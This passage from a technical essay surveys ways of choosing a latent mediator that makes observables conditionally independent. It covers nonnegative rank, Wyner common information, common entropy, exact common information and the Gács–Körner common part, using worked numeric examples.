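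A unique latent can still be a copy of the data. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (Wang and Yuan, 2026) analyses an array that corresponds to three bits of which exactly one is 1, each with probability 1/3. No two of the possible combinations differ in only one bit, so the argument for the parity triple applies and every mediator must identify the combination. The only latent with three values is therefore a copy. Kruskal's condition does not detect this uniqueness, because it requires the three Kruskal ranks to add up to at least 8 and here they add up to 3. Wang and Yuan also show that the latent is unique only because probabilities cannot be negative. If negative probabilities were allowed, infinitely many sums of three terms would give the same distribution.

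For two observables Kruskal's condition can never hold. Subtracting 1 from each Kruskal rank puts it in a form that applies to any number of observables. For a pair it becomes

(I1 − 1) + (I2 − 1) ≥ 2k − 1.

A table with k rows has a Kruskal rank of at most k, so the left side is at most 2k − 2. As Wang and Yuan note, it is always at least one less than the inequality requires.

### Zeros that can rescue a pair

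Two observables can still determine the latent if some of their values are impossible under some latent values. Wang and Yuan give a test of whether a known mediator with k values is the only one with that many. The test requires k values of X1 and k values of X2 that can be paired so that the two values in each pair sometimes occur together, but the X1 value of one pair never occurs with the X2 value of another. If such pairs exist, no mediator has fewer than k values, and the known one is the only mediator with exactly k, apart from relabelling. In the shared bit example, the pairs are X1 = (0, 0) with X2 = (0, 0), and X1 = (1, 0) with X2 = (1, 0). The bit A is therefore the only mediator with two values, and a cap of k = 2 selects it.

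This test requires that, for every latent value, each observable has a value that occurs only with that latent value. The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker. Suppose k is 3, and draw a triangle with one corner for each latent value. X1's factor has three entries for each value of X1, one per latent value. If we rescale these entries to add up to 1, we can plot each value of X1 as a point in the triangle. A value that occurs with only one latent value is at a corner, so the stricter test requires a point at every corner. The sufficiently scattered condition, as *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) describes it, requires only that the smallest convex shape around the points contain the circle inscribed in the triangle.

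*Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) states the condition for any k. Every vector (v1, ..., vk) without negative entries that satisfies

v1 + ... + vk ≥ √(k − 1) × √(v1² + ... + vk²)

must be a sum of the factor's columns with nonnegative weights. A second, milder requirement excludes some borderline cases: apart from relabelling the latent values, no other set of k perpendicular directions may enclose all the columns. If both factors meet the two requirements and k equals the ordinary rank of the joint distribution, the factorization is unique up to relabelling and rescaling.

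This does not help with the noisy copy. For k = 2 the inequality holds for every vector without negative entries, so the condition is as strict as the test with paired values. That test requires some combinations never to occur, but all four occur in the noisy copy. For larger k, how likely the condition is to hold depends on the data. *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) notes that a factor is more likely to satisfy the condition when its observable has more values. But *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) considers it unlikely in practice that both factors will, because one typically has many zeros while the other often does not, as in recommender systems and imaging.

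### The cost of finding the latent

Joel Cohen and Uriel Rothblum posed the problem of computing the nonnegative rank and gave an algorithm whose running time grows faster than exponentially. Vavasis later proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Even deciding whether the nonnegative rank equals the ordinary rank is NP-hard.

His proof translates factorization into geometry. For k = 3, the task is to fit a triangle inside a given polygon so that it covers a given set of points. If the polygon is the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the points are (0, 1/2), (1, 1/2), (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 3/4), exactly two triangles fit, so the corresponding distribution has exactly two mediators with three values. Vavasis uses the choice between the two triangles to represent a true-or-false variable. He combines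 many such choices in a higher dimension to encode any instance of 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a list of logical conditions. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) proves that the set of factorizations can be arbitrarily complicated.

Exact factorization is hard only when k is allowed to grow. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm that finds exact factorizations in polynomial time for any fixed k. However, *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proves that finding the best approximation is NP-hard with only two terms, even when the matrix entries are whole numbers of moderate size. Matthew Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness for the same problem a month earlier. Both results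 concern squared error, whereas leftover dependence corresponds to divergence, but they show that a small k does not by itself make the best approximation easy to find.

Researchers use iterative methods that improve one factor while holding the other fixed. Finesso and Spreij analyse one that never increases the divergence but can stop at a local optimum. A poor fit with k classes may therefore mean that the method missed a better fit. Running it from many starting points reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

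### Choosing k from data

Allman and colleagues assume that the number of classes is known. With real data, a common way to choose it is to fit models with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compare them in a way that offsets the advantage of a larger k.

One method is to fit each model to part of the data and compute the likelihood of the rest. This rules out the most extreme copy, the row number, if the held-out data contain even one combination of answers that is missing from the data used for fitting. A model with one class per row gives such a combination zero probability, which makes its held-out likelihood zero.

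Information criteria instead use all the data and penalize each free parameter. With N observations, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts (ln N)/2 from the log-likelihood per parameter, and the Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts 1. For the troupe with three diners, the total correlation of the three illnesses is 0.155 bits, so a model with two classes improves the natural log-likelihood by an average of 0.107 per night over a model with one. But it has seven parameters instead of three. On typical data, the improvement exceeds the added penalty after about 38 nights under AIC and about 83 under BIC. A third class would add four more parameters without improving the fit in the long run, since two classes already reproduce the distribution exactly.

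Neither method can distinguish between latents that imply the same distribution of the observables. For the noisy copy, the copy of X1 and the symmetric latent have equal likelihoods on any data, including held-out data. The parameter count is also misleading, because only three of the model's five parameters affect the distribution of the observables.

The selected k can also depend on sample size. Answers to Lee and Gu's similarly worded survey questions remain dependent within each class. With a small sample, the criteria may not select extra classes to account for this dependence, but with a large one they often will, even if the population contains no further types of people.

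### Continuous latents

A cap on the number of values cannot apply to a continuous latent, and limiting its dimensions is not enough, because the digits of one real number can encode all the observables. The constraint must instead restrict how the observables depend on the latent. Karakasis and Saad describe a model by Francis Bach and Michael Jordan in which two sets of measurements are each a linear function of a shared latent, plus a constant and normally distributed noise. A linear function cannot pick out alternate digits of a number, and the noise obscures the later digits anyway.

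Linearity and noise restrict the form of the latent but do not determine it when there are two observables. Suppose two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.49, and let a and b be their correlations with a one-dimensional latent. The latent is a mediator exactly when ab = 0.49. Suppes and Zanotti's example has a = b = 0.7, but a = 0.98 and b = 0.5 also work. With a = 1, the latent is a copy of the first variable. Requiring every observable to contain some noise rules out a = 1 but not a = 0.999.

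As in the discrete case, a third observable settles the matter. If the three correlations are 0.56 (first and second), 0.48 (first and third) and 0.42 (second and third), then

a² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64,

so a is 0.8, and the other two correlations with the latent are 0.7 and 0.6. Only the overall sign of the latent remains free. These conclusions depend on the assumption of linearity. Karakasis and Saad warn that when researchers choose the functions from a rich class, the functions themselves can create an agreement between two sets of measurements that have nothing real in common.

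### The objection that the analyst imposes k

An obvious objection to the cap is that the analyst has to choose k, by deciding how much leftover dependence is negligible. In principle, the analyst could instead set k to the nonnegative rank of P(X), but that rank is sensitive to tiny changes and doesn't reflect how strong a dependence is. Almost any small random disturbance of the shared bit's 16 joint probabilities raises the rank from 2 to 4, and a copy of X1 then has as few values as any mediator. If the noisy copy flipped its bit with probability 0.49, the two bits would share only 0.0003 bits of information, but an exact mediator would still need two values.

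The cap is appealing because it is simple and data can refute it. *Restricted Hidden Cardinality Constraints in Causal Models* (2021) applies this idea to hidden causes. A common cause with at most k values cannot explain a joint distribution whose nonnegative rank exceeds k. As a quick check, an ordinary rank above k already rules out such a cause.

*When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?* (2012) gives another test, which works for any number of observables. Call a combination of values a strong mode if its probability exceeds the total probability of all combinations that differ from it in exactly one observable. A sum of k product distributions has at most k strong modes, because each strong mode of the sum must be a strong mode of at least one of its terms, and a product distribution has at most one. In the parity triple, each of the four possible combinations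 is a strong mode, so the latent needs at least four values.

This defence is convincing when there are many observables and few classes, because the data can then rule out a wrong k, and the right k usually determines the latent. It fails for two binary observables, because a latent with one value can explain them only if they are independent, while a latent with two values can explain any joint distribution.

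The number of values is also a crude measure of how much information a latent holds. If a latent has a thousand values, one with probability 0.999 and the rest equally likely, its entropy is about 0.02 bits. A cap of two values would exclude this latent but allow a fair coin flip, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

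## Choosing the mediator that carries the least information

The information that a latent holds about the observables, I(X; Λ), is a finer measure than its number of values. It never exceeds the latent's entropy, so a latent with a thousand values and 0.02 bits of entropy counts as small. In 1975 Wyner proposed choosing, among all mediators, one for which this information is as low as possible. For two observables, the minimum is the Wyner common information:

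C(X1; X2) = min I(X1, X2; Λ), over all mediators Λ.

If the observables have finitely many values, some mediator always attains the minimum. Karakasis and Saad note that such a mediator needs no more values than there are combinations of observed values.

### What a mediator must carry

A mediator always carries at least as much information as the observables share. Learning Λ in addition to X2 cannot reduce what we know about X1, so

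I(X1; X2) ≤ I(X1; X2, Λ) = I(X1; Λ) + I(X1; X2 | Λ).

The last term is zero for a mediator, so I(X1; X2) ≤ I(X1; Λ) ≤ I(X1, X2; Λ). The Wyner common information is therefore at least the mutual information I(X1; X2).

To see where any excess comes from, take the formula that Ver Steeg and Galstyan use to score a latent and set the leftover dependence to zero. For two observables it becomes

I(X1, X2; Λ) = I(X1; Λ) + I(X2; Λ) − I(X1; X2).

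The last term does not depend on the latent, so Wyner's criterion amounts to minimising what Λ reveals about X1 plus what it reveals about X2. For a mediator, I(X1; Λ) − I(X1; X2) equals I(X1; Λ | X2), the information that Λ adds about X1 for someone who already knows X2. The identity can therefore also take this form:

I(X1, X2; Λ) = I(X1; X2) + I(X1; Λ | X2) + I(X2; Λ | X1).

Every mediator carries the mutual information between X1 and X2, plus any information it has about one observable that the other doesn't provide. A copy of X1 adds H(X1 | X2), the information private to X1, and a copy of both observables also adds H(X2 | X1). In the shared bit example, the copy of X1 carries 2 bits because it includes B as well as A, and the copy of both carries 3 because it also includes C. A alone carries 1 bit, which equals the mutual information, so no mediator can carry less.

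A is also the only mediator that carries this little information, apart from versions of A that are relabelled or have extra randomness added. *Exact Common Information* (Kumar, Li and El Gamal, 2014) proves that every mediator determines any variable that one can compute from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. Every mediator in this example therefore determines A, which already accounts for the full 1 bit.

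The least information a mediator can carry usually exceeds the mutual information between the observables. Wyner credited M. Kaplan with the exact condition for equality, which is that each observable consists of a shared variable V and a remainder, and the two remainders are independent given V. Otherwise, every mediator carries some information about one observable that the other doesn't provide.

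### The noisy copy

In the noisy copy, X2 differs from X1 with probability 0.1, and many two-valued latents are exact mediators. Wyner showed that the one that carries the least information is the symmetric mediator from the previous section, which lies midway between the observables. Flipping X1 with probability 0.053 gives Λ, and flipping Λ with probability 0.053 gives X2. X1 and X2 differ when exactly one of the flips occurs, which has probability 2 × 0.053 × 0.947, or about 0.1.

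A short argument shows that nothing else does as well. For a mediator,

I(X1, X2; Λ) = H(X1, X2) − H(X1 | Λ) − H(X2 | Λ),

so the aim is to leave each bit as uncertain as possible given Λ. Let t1 be the probability that X1 is 1 given the latent value, minus the probability that it is 0, and define t2 in the same way for X2. The bits are independent given Λ, so they agree with probability (1 + t1t2)/2. They must agree 90% of the time overall, so t1t2 must average 0.8.

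The entropy of a bit depends only on t², and it falls at an increasing rate as t² rises. For a given average of t², the bits are therefore most uncertain when t² is constant. That average, taken over both bits, cannot be below 0.8, because (t1² + t2²)/2 is never less than t1t2, which averages 0.8. The best possible latent has t1 = t2 = ±0.894 for every value, or probabilities of 0.053 and 0.947.

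A bit that is 1 with probability 0.053 has an entropy of 0.298 bits, so the minimum is 1.469 − 2 × 0.298 = 0.873 bits. A copy of one observable carries 1 bit, and a copy of both carries 1.469. The criterion selects one latent, up to extra randomness, whereas limiting the latent to two values leaves infinitely many. This latent is not a function of the data. When the observed bits differ, Λ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and when both are 0, it has a 0.3% chance of being 1.

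The least information a mediator can carry also reflects the strength of the dependence, which the nonnegative rank does not. If the flip probability were 0.49 instead of 0.1, a copy of X1 would still carry 1 bit, but the minimum would drop to 0.029 bits, which is still about a hundred times the mutual information.

The same proof works for any two positively correlated bits for which 01 and 10 are equally likely, a case that Witsenhausen solved by a different method. The two actors are an example, and for them the criterion does not select the true cause, the tainted food. The food carries 0.269 bits about who is ill, but the minimum is 0.264 bits. The latent that attains this minimum has one value on 7.8% of nights, when each actor falls ill with probability 0.891, and another on all other nights, when the probability is 0.109. The criterion therefore ranks a fictitious cause slightly ahead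 of the real one, and both far ahead of a copy of the leading lady's illness, which carries 0.658 bits. Nothing in the definition ensures that the criterion selects the actual cause, and data on only two observables can't distinguish it from the fictitious one.

Few other distributions have a known solution. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, attribute the difficulty to the set of mediators not being convex, which means that an average of two mediators need not be a mediator. For the noisy copy, suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether Λ copies X1 or X2. When Λ is 0, the pair 00 has probability 0.9, 01 and 10 have probability 0.05 each, and 11 never occurs. If X1 and X2 were independent given Λ, 11 would have a positive probability, so they are still dependent and this average of two mediators is not a mediator. Standard methods for convex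 problems are therefore not guaranteed to find the minimum.

### When a copy is the cheapest mediator

Choosing the mediator that carries the least information does not always rule out a copy of an observable, even when there are only two observables and other mediators exist. Suppose X1 is a fair bit and X2 reports it correctly, but is missing with probability p. Kumar and colleagues take the Wyner common information of this pair from earlier work by Paul Cuff. It is 1 bit if p is at most 0.5, and the entropy of a coin with bias p if p is larger.

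At p = 0.3, a copy of X1 attains the minimum, although the observables share only 0.7 bits. At p = 0.9, a copy of X1 still carries 1 bit and a copy of X2 carries 0.569, but the minimum is 0.469. The best latent contains the value of X1 on 20% of occasions: the 10% on which X2 contains it and another 10% chosen at random. This latent reveals more about X1 than a copy of X2 does, but it carries less information overall because the additional cases obscure whether the value is missing from X2, which is information private to X2.

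### Gaussian observables

For two normally distributed observables with correlation ρ, the criterion solves a problem that a limit on dimensions could not. A latent that is jointly normal with them is a mediator exactly when its correlations a and b with the two observables satisfy ab = ρ. The identity for mediators then gives

I(X1, X2; Λ) = ½ log2 [(1 − ρ²) / ((1 − a²)(1 − b²))].

Since ab is fixed, the denominator is largest when a and b both equal √ρ (taking ρ to be positive). The least information is then

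C(X1; X2) = ½ log2 [(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)].

Suppes and Zanotti used this latent as their example of a mediator that does not copy the data, and Wyner's criterion gives the reason to prefer it. When the observables have a correlation of 0.9, the latent has a correlation of 0.949 with each of them and carries about 2.12 bits, compared with the 1.20 bits of mutual information between them. The latent carries 2.89 bits if a is raised to 0.99, and 4.49 bits if a is raised to 0.999. A copy has a = 1 and carries infinitely many bits, since specifying a real number exactly takes unlimited digits. The criterion therefore penalises near-copies as well as copies.

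This calculation considers only normal latents. Xu, Liu and Chen (2013), in *Wyner's Common Information*, prove that no other latent does better. Scale both observables to variance 1, and let D1 and D2 be the mean squared errors of the best estimates of X1 and X2 from Λ. Estimating a normal variable with mean squared error D requires at least ½ log2(1/D) bits, so

I(X1, X2; Λ) ≥ ½ log2 [(1 − ρ²) / (D1D2)].

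The two errors cannot both be large. The average of (X1 − X2)² is 2(1 − ρ). Because the observables are independent given Λ, this average equals D1 + D2 plus the mean squared difference between the two estimates. The sum D1 + D2 is therefore at most 2(1 − ρ), so the product D1D2 is at most (1 − ρ)². Substituting this maximum product into the bound gives the formula for C. At a correlation of 0.9, each error is 0.1 for the mediator that carries the least information.

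*Lower bound on Wyner's Common Information* (Sula and Gastpar, 2021) gives a bound for non-normal continuous distributions by comparing a pair of observables with the normal pair that has the same variances and correlation. The Wyner common information is at least that of the normal pair minus the divergence of the actual distribution from the normal one. This bound can exceed the mutual information, but for a distribution far from normal it can be negative and therefore useless.

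The bound is exact when both observables are the same signal plus independent normal noise of equal strength. If two microphones record a voice in this way, the voice is a mediator with the least information, whatever its distribution. This result requires the noise to be equal. Suppose the voice is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.98 with a good recording and 0.5 with a poor one. The recordings then have a correlation of 0.49, and the voice carries 2.34 bits about them. The criterion instead selects a latent that has a correlation of 0.7 with both recordings and carries 0.77 bits. The voice carries more information because the good recording contains a lot of detail about it that the poor one lacks.

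### The Gray–Wyner network

Wyner's minimum is also the solution to a data compression problem. An encoder observes a long series of pairs (X1, X2), and one receiver must recover every X1 while another must recover every X2. The encoder has a common link to both receivers and a private link to each. Robert Gray and Wyner showed that the total rate over the three links must be at least H(X1, X2) bits per pair and that some schemes reach this minimum. Among those schemes, the lowest rate on the common link is the Wyner common information. For the noisy copy, the encoder can send 0.873 bits per pair on the common link and 0.298 on each private link, a total of 1.469. A latent that copies X1 corresponds to sending X1 on the common link at 1 bit per pair and the remaining 0.469 bits on the second receiver's private link. The total is the same, but the second receiver also gets details of X1 that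 it does not need.

### Adding observables

Liu, Xu and Chen (2010), in *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables*, extend the definition to any number of observables by taking the minimum of I(X; Λ) over all latents that make them independent. They also extend the coding result to a network with one receiver per observable. The identity for mediators becomes

I(X; Λ) = I(X1; Λ) + ... + I(Xn; Λ) − TC(X).

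The mutual information of a pair is a lower bound on the information a mediator must carry, but the total correlation of several observables can exceed that minimum. Three copies of one fair coin flip have a total correlation of 2 bits, yet the flip itself is a mediator that carries only 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give bounds on the minimum that hold for any number of observables. It is at least the mutual information between any group of observables and the rest, because the two groups are independent given the mediator. It is at most the entropy of any n − 1 of the observables, because a copy of them is a mediator.

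Adding an observable can never reduce the minimum, because a mediator for the larger set is also a mediator for the smaller one and carries no more information about the smaller set than about the larger. The name "common information" suggests the opposite, since what a group has in common should shrink or stay the same as the group grows. Liu and colleagues remark that the name may no longer suit more than two variables. The minimum measures how much information a mediator must carry to explain all the dependence, and additional observables can bring more dependence to explain.

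Minimizing the mediator's information can't exclude a copy of the data when every mediator contains one. For the three pairwise bits, each pair of observables has a Wyner common information of 1 bit, but all three together have 3 bits, as much as a full copy, because every mediator determines all the data. Similarly, each pair in the parity triple is independent, so its mediator needs no information, but a mediator for all three bits needs 2 bits, as much as a copy of any two of them.

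Many observables can also make the criterion more useful. Suppose each observable is a copy of one hidden fair coin, with each copy's value flipped independently with probability 0.053. Any two of them form the noisy copy. Xu and colleagues prove that the coin remains a least-information mediator for any number of observables. If another mediator carried less information, at least one pair of observables would be more uncertain given that mediator than given the coin, which the solution for two bits rules out.

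| Number of observables | Information carried by the hidden coin | Cost of copying all but one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.873 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1.469 |
| 4 | 0.979 | 1.848 |

All figures are in bits. With more observables, the coin can be inferred almost perfectly from the data, so the middle column approaches the coin's entropy of 1 bit. The information carried by a copy keeps rising because the copy includes more private noise. The coin carries only 13% less information than a copy for two observables, but almost 50% less for four.

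With a continuous latent, the information has no such ceiling. If n normally distributed observables all have correlation ρ with each other, Xu and colleagues find that the minimum is

C(X1; ...; Xn) = ½ log2 [1 + nρ / (1 − ρ)].

At a correlation of 0.9, this information is 2.12 bits for two observables, 3.25 for ten and 4.91 for a hundred. It grows without bound because each added observable helps locate the latent more precisely. A fixed limit on the information would therefore exclude this latent once there were enough observables, even though its relation to each one had not changed.

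### Charging for entropy instead

Information about the observables is only part of what a latent contains. Its entropy splits into two terms:

H(Λ) = I(X; Λ) + H(Λ | X).

The second term is the uncertainty that remains about the latent once all the data are known. Wyner's criterion leaves this term out, so tainted food alone scores the same as tainted food together with a hundred coin tosses. Penalizing the latent's entropy rules out the coin tosses.

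Kumar and colleagues define the common entropy of two observables as the lowest entropy a mediator between them can have. This is at least the Wyner common information, because a mediator's entropy is at least the information it carries about the observables. Common entropy is zero only when the observables are independent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that minimising entropy may be more meaningful than minimising the number of factors in applications such as recommender systems.

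For the noisy copy, the two measures select different latents. Consider first the latents with two values. As the previous section showed, the probability that X2 is 1 must be some number u between 0 and 0.1 for one latent value and some number v between 0.9 and 1 for the other. Since X2 is 1 half the time overall, the second latent value has probability

P(Λ = 1) = (0.5 − u) / (v − u).

This probability falls as either u or v rises. It is lowest when u = 0.1 and v = 1, where it is 0.4/0.9 = 4/9, and highest when u = 0 and v = 0.9, where it is 5/9. A two-valued latent has less entropy the more unequal its probabilities are, so its entropy is lowest at these two extremes, at 0.991 bits.

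Two latent values are enough to reach the least entropy. Kumar and colleagues prove that in a mediator of least entropy, no two latent values can allow the same set of values of X2. If two did, moving their distributions slightly apart could make their probabilities more unequal and reduce the entropy. X2 is a bit, so it has only three possible sets of allowed values (just 0, just 1, or both), which limits the latent to three values. They then check each remaining case and find that two suffice.

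The first extreme is the lopsided mediator of the previous section. Its less likely value determines both bits, and its more likely value leaves them with a combined entropy of 2 × 0.469 = 0.938, so the latent carries 1.469 − (5/9) × 0.938 = 0.948 bits of information about them. The other extreme is the mirror image, which has a value of probability 4/9 that fixes both bits at 0. Swapping 0 and 1 exchanges these two latents but leaves the noisy copy unchanged, so the distribution gives no basis for choosing between them. Minimising entropy therefore doesn't determine the latent, but minimising information does, apart from extra randomness.

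| Mediator for the noisy copy | Information | Own randomness | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of both observables | 1.469 | 0 | 1.469 |
| Copy of one observable | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lopsided, or its mirror image | 0.948 | 0.043 | 0.991 |
| Symmetric | 0.873 | 0.127 | 1 |

The symmetric latent carries the least information because its randomness hides private details of each observable. A penalty on entropy counts this useful randomness the same as irrelevant coin tosses. As a result, the symmetric latent has the same entropy as a copy of one observable, and by this measure even the best mediator improves on that copy by only 0.009 bits.

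In the example with missing reports, minimizing the mediator's entropy gives a copy of one observable for every p. Kumar and colleagues show that the minimum, called the common entropy, is the smaller of H(X1) and H(X2). At p = 0.9 the minimizer is a copy of X2, which has three values and 0.569 bits of entropy. The latent that minimizes Wyner's criterion carries only 0.469 bits of information but has 0.922 bits of entropy. A copy of X1 has fewer values than either but 1 bit of entropy, so minimizing entropy, information and number of values gives three different mediators.

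Karakasis and Saad describe a stricter version that allows only latents that are functions of the data. Such a latent has no randomness of its own, so the information it carries about the data equals its entropy. For the noisy copy, the function must sort the four combinations into groups within which the two bits are independent. Grouping 00 with 11 fails because the bits would always agree within the group. With two groups, only sorting by X1 or by X2 works. The minimum is therefore 1 bit, reached only by copying X1 or X2, so the restriction rules out every latent that carries less information than a copy of one observable.

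### Generating the observables exactly

Common entropy also has a practical interpretation. Suppose one device must produce X1 and another must produce X2, with the right joint distribution, using a shared random message and their own private randomness. The message is a mediator. Kumar and colleagues define the exact common information as the shortest average length of the message, in bits. This length is at least the common entropy and less than 1 bit above it, because a message must have a whole number of bits.

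Producing many independent pairs at once spreads the excess from rounding over all of them, and can also reduce the entropy per pair. For example, if two bits are never both 1 and the other three combinations are equally likely, the least entropy for one pair is 0.918 bits. For two pairs together, Kumar and colleagues give a mediator with probabilities 4/9, 3/9, 1/9 and 1/9. Its entropy is 1.753 bits, or 0.876 per pair. Wyner common information is additive over independent pairs, so batching them does not reduce it per pair. The least-entropy explanation of a distribution can therefore depend on whether one treats the observations singly or in batches.

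The limit for ever larger batches is the exact common information rate, which some authors call the exact common information. It lies between the common entropy and the Wyner common information, which is the corresponding rate when the devices are allowed an error that vanishes as the batches grow. For the example with missing reports, Kumar and colleagues proved that the exact and approximate rates are equal. They left open whether this always holds and whether a formula for one pair could give the exact rate.

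Yu (2026), in *Exact Common Information and Exact Channel Synthesis for Correlated Discrete Sources*, proved such a formula for all pairs of observables with finitely many values. It modifies Wyner's cost, which for a mediator is

average of log2(1/P(X1, X2)) − H(X1 | Λ) − H(X2 | Λ).

Wyner's version takes the average treating X1 and X2 as independent given each latent value. The exact version keeps their separate distributions given that value but uses the joint distribution that makes the average largest. The exact rate is the minimum of the resulting quantity over all mediators.

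In the noisy copy, the symmetric latent is also the best choice under this formula. Given the latent's value, each bit differs from it with probability 0.053. If the differences occur independently, the two bits disagree 10% of the time, but if they never occur together, the bits disagree 10.6% of the time. Because disagreements are the less likely outcomes, this raises the average in the formula, and the required information increases from 0.873 to 0.890 bits. Exact generation therefore requires more bits than approximate generation here, but still fewer than the 0.991 needed for a single pair.

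The gap between exact and approximate generation is larger for a normal pair. Yu and Tan conjectured that, for a pair with correlation ρ, the exact rate exceeds the Wyner common information by ρ/(1 + ρ) nats, and Yu confirmed this in *Exact Common Information and Exact Channel Synthesis for Correlated Gaussian Sources* (2026). At a correlation of 0.9, exact generation takes 2.81 bits per pair and approximate generation takes 2.12. Exact generation must use a discrete latent because a continuous one has infinite entropy.

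### Common entropy as a test for hidden causes

Kocaoglu and colleagues infer causes from the size of the smallest mediator, measured by either its number of values or its entropy. If a hidden cause with fewer values than either observable explains all the dependence, then a mediator of that size exists. They prove that if X1 also affects X2 directly and the probabilities are chosen at random, then with probability one no mediator that small exists. They conjecture a similar result for entropy, that a direct effect usually forces every mediator to have an entropy close to the smaller of H(X1) and H(X2). A mediator with much lower entropy would then be evidence that a hidden common cause accounts for the whole correlation.

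To apply this idea, they developed an algorithm called LatentSearch, which reduces the loss

I(X1; X2 | Λ) + β H(Λ),

where β sets the price of entropy. It begins with any rule P(Λ | X) and repeatedly replaces it with

P(λ | x1, x2) ∝ P(λ | x1) × P(λ | x2) / P(λ)^(1−β),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Wherever the algorithm settles, a small change to the rule has no first-order effect on the loss, but this need not be the global minimum. As *Quantum causal inference in the presence of hidden common causes* (2021) describes the full test, a second procedure runs LatentSearch several times and keeps the smallest entropy among the latents that make the observables independent. If every run misses the best latent, the test can mistake a hidden cause for a direct effect. The 2021 paper extends the approach to quantum systems.

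Kocaoglu and colleagues tested their conjecture on simulated data and found that the method identified the correct causal structure with probability close to 1. On the Adult dataset, a common benchmark, it recovered nearly the same connections between variables as a standard BIC-based method. That agreement depended on a carefully chosen entropy threshold, so it is weaker evidence than the simulation results, where the true structure is known.

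The noisy copy, with X1 directly causing X2, shows why the threshold matters. With a flip probability of 0.1, the common entropy is 0.991 bits out of a possible 1, so the test correctly indicates a direct effect. With a flip probability of 0.4, the least-entropy mediator has probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6 and an entropy of 0.65 bits. With any threshold above 0.65, the test would wrongly attribute the correlation to a hidden cause. A weak direct effect can therefore resemble a simple common cause. This does not contradict the conjecture, which concerns most distributions, not all.

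Even when a common cause exists, the mediator with the least entropy may not be that cause. In the theatre example, tainted food has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The lowest possible entropy is 0.328 bits, for a latent that makes both actors ill on 6% of nights and gives each an independent 11.7% chance of illness on the others. This low value correctly suggests that a simple common cause could explain the illnesses, but someone who took the latent to be the tainted food would wrongly conclude that tainted food always makes people ill, and would underestimate how often the food is tainted. *The most likely common cause* (2023) assumes that a common cause exists, addresses the problem of identifying it, and discusses the drawbacks of using least entropy to do so.

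## Requiring that each observable reveal the latent

Another constraint requires that each observable alone determine the latent's value. It restricts which information the latent may hold, whereas limits on the latent's values, information or entropy restrict the amount. In the shared bit example, where X1 = (A, B) and X2 = (A, C), the bit A meets the requirement because both observables contain it. A copy of X1 fails because someone who sees only X2 cannot tell whether B is 0 or 1.

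A latent that meets this requirement is called redundant, and it need not be a mediator. The constant latent is always redundant, so the natural question is how large a redundant latent can be, whereas for mediators it was how small they can be.

### The common part

Péter Gács and János Körner asked this question in 1973, two years before Wyner published his definition. They considered every variable W that one can compute exactly from X1 alone and also from X2 alone:

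W = f(X1) = g(X2).

The common part is the variable of this kind with the highest entropy. If two people each see a different observable, both can write down the common part's value without communicating.

Karakasis and Saad illustrate the definition with two camera systems that label the traffic at an intersection. One system labels both sedans and SUVs as cars, while the other distinguishes them. A third system must translate both sets of labels into a single set, so that the two translations always agree. Calling everything an "object" would meet this requirement but convey no information. The finest labelling that works is light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person. It doesn't distinguish sedans from SUVs, because only one of the systems can detect the difference.

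The common part is visible in the table of joint probabilities. For the shared bit, with each observable's two bits written side by side, the table is:

| | X2 = 00 | X2 = 01 | X2 = 10 | X2 = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Two possible combinations are linked if they lie in the same row or column. A redundant variable can be computed from X1 alone, so it is constant along each row, and from X2 alone, so it is constant along each column. It therefore has the same value for all combinations connected by a chain of links. These connected groups are the blocks of the table, so every redundant variable is a function of the block label. The block label is itself redundant, because each row and each column belongs to only one block. The common part is therefore the block label,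 which is unique apart from relabelling. This table has two blocks, which correspond to A = 0 and A = 1.

For any redundant W, the mutual information splits into two terms:

I(X1; X2) = H(W) + I(X1; X2 | W).

The entropy of the common part therefore never exceeds the mutual information, and the difference between them is the dependence that remains once the common part is known. In the shared bit example, the difference is zero. If C were a noisy copy of B instead of an independent bit, the common part would still be A, but 0.531 bits of dependence would remain.

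For several observables, one can take the common part of the first two, then the common part of that variable and the third, and so on. Karakasis and Saad credit this construction to Tyagi and colleagues. Adding an observable never enlarges the common part. In the example of the three pairwise bits, X1 and X2 have V in common, but V is independent of X3 = (T, U), so the three observables have only a constant in common. Wyner common information, by contrast, never decreases as observables are added.

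### Why the common part is usually constant

If every combination of values of X1 and X2 is possible, their common part is constant. Suppose f(X1) always equals g(X2), and fix a value of X1. Any value of X2 can occur with it, so g(X2) must equal that same f(X1) for every value of X2.

The two bits in the noisy copy can take all four combinations of values, so their common part has zero entropy, even though they share 0.531 bits of information. The same is true of the two actors, since every combination of illness and health can occur. Karakasis and Saad give another example using the three independent bits from the shared bit example. X1 is 1 only when A and B are both 1, and X2 is 1 only when A and C are both 1. A is still a mediator, but an observable that is 0 no longer reveals whether A is 0, and the common part is constant.

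The argument extends to a pair of normally distributed variables, because every region of their joint values has positive probability unless the correlation is exactly 1 or −1. At a correlation of 0.999, the pair shares about 4.5 bits of information, yet only a constant can be determined exactly from either one alone. Gács and Körner made the general point in the title of their paper, *Common information is far less than mutual information*.

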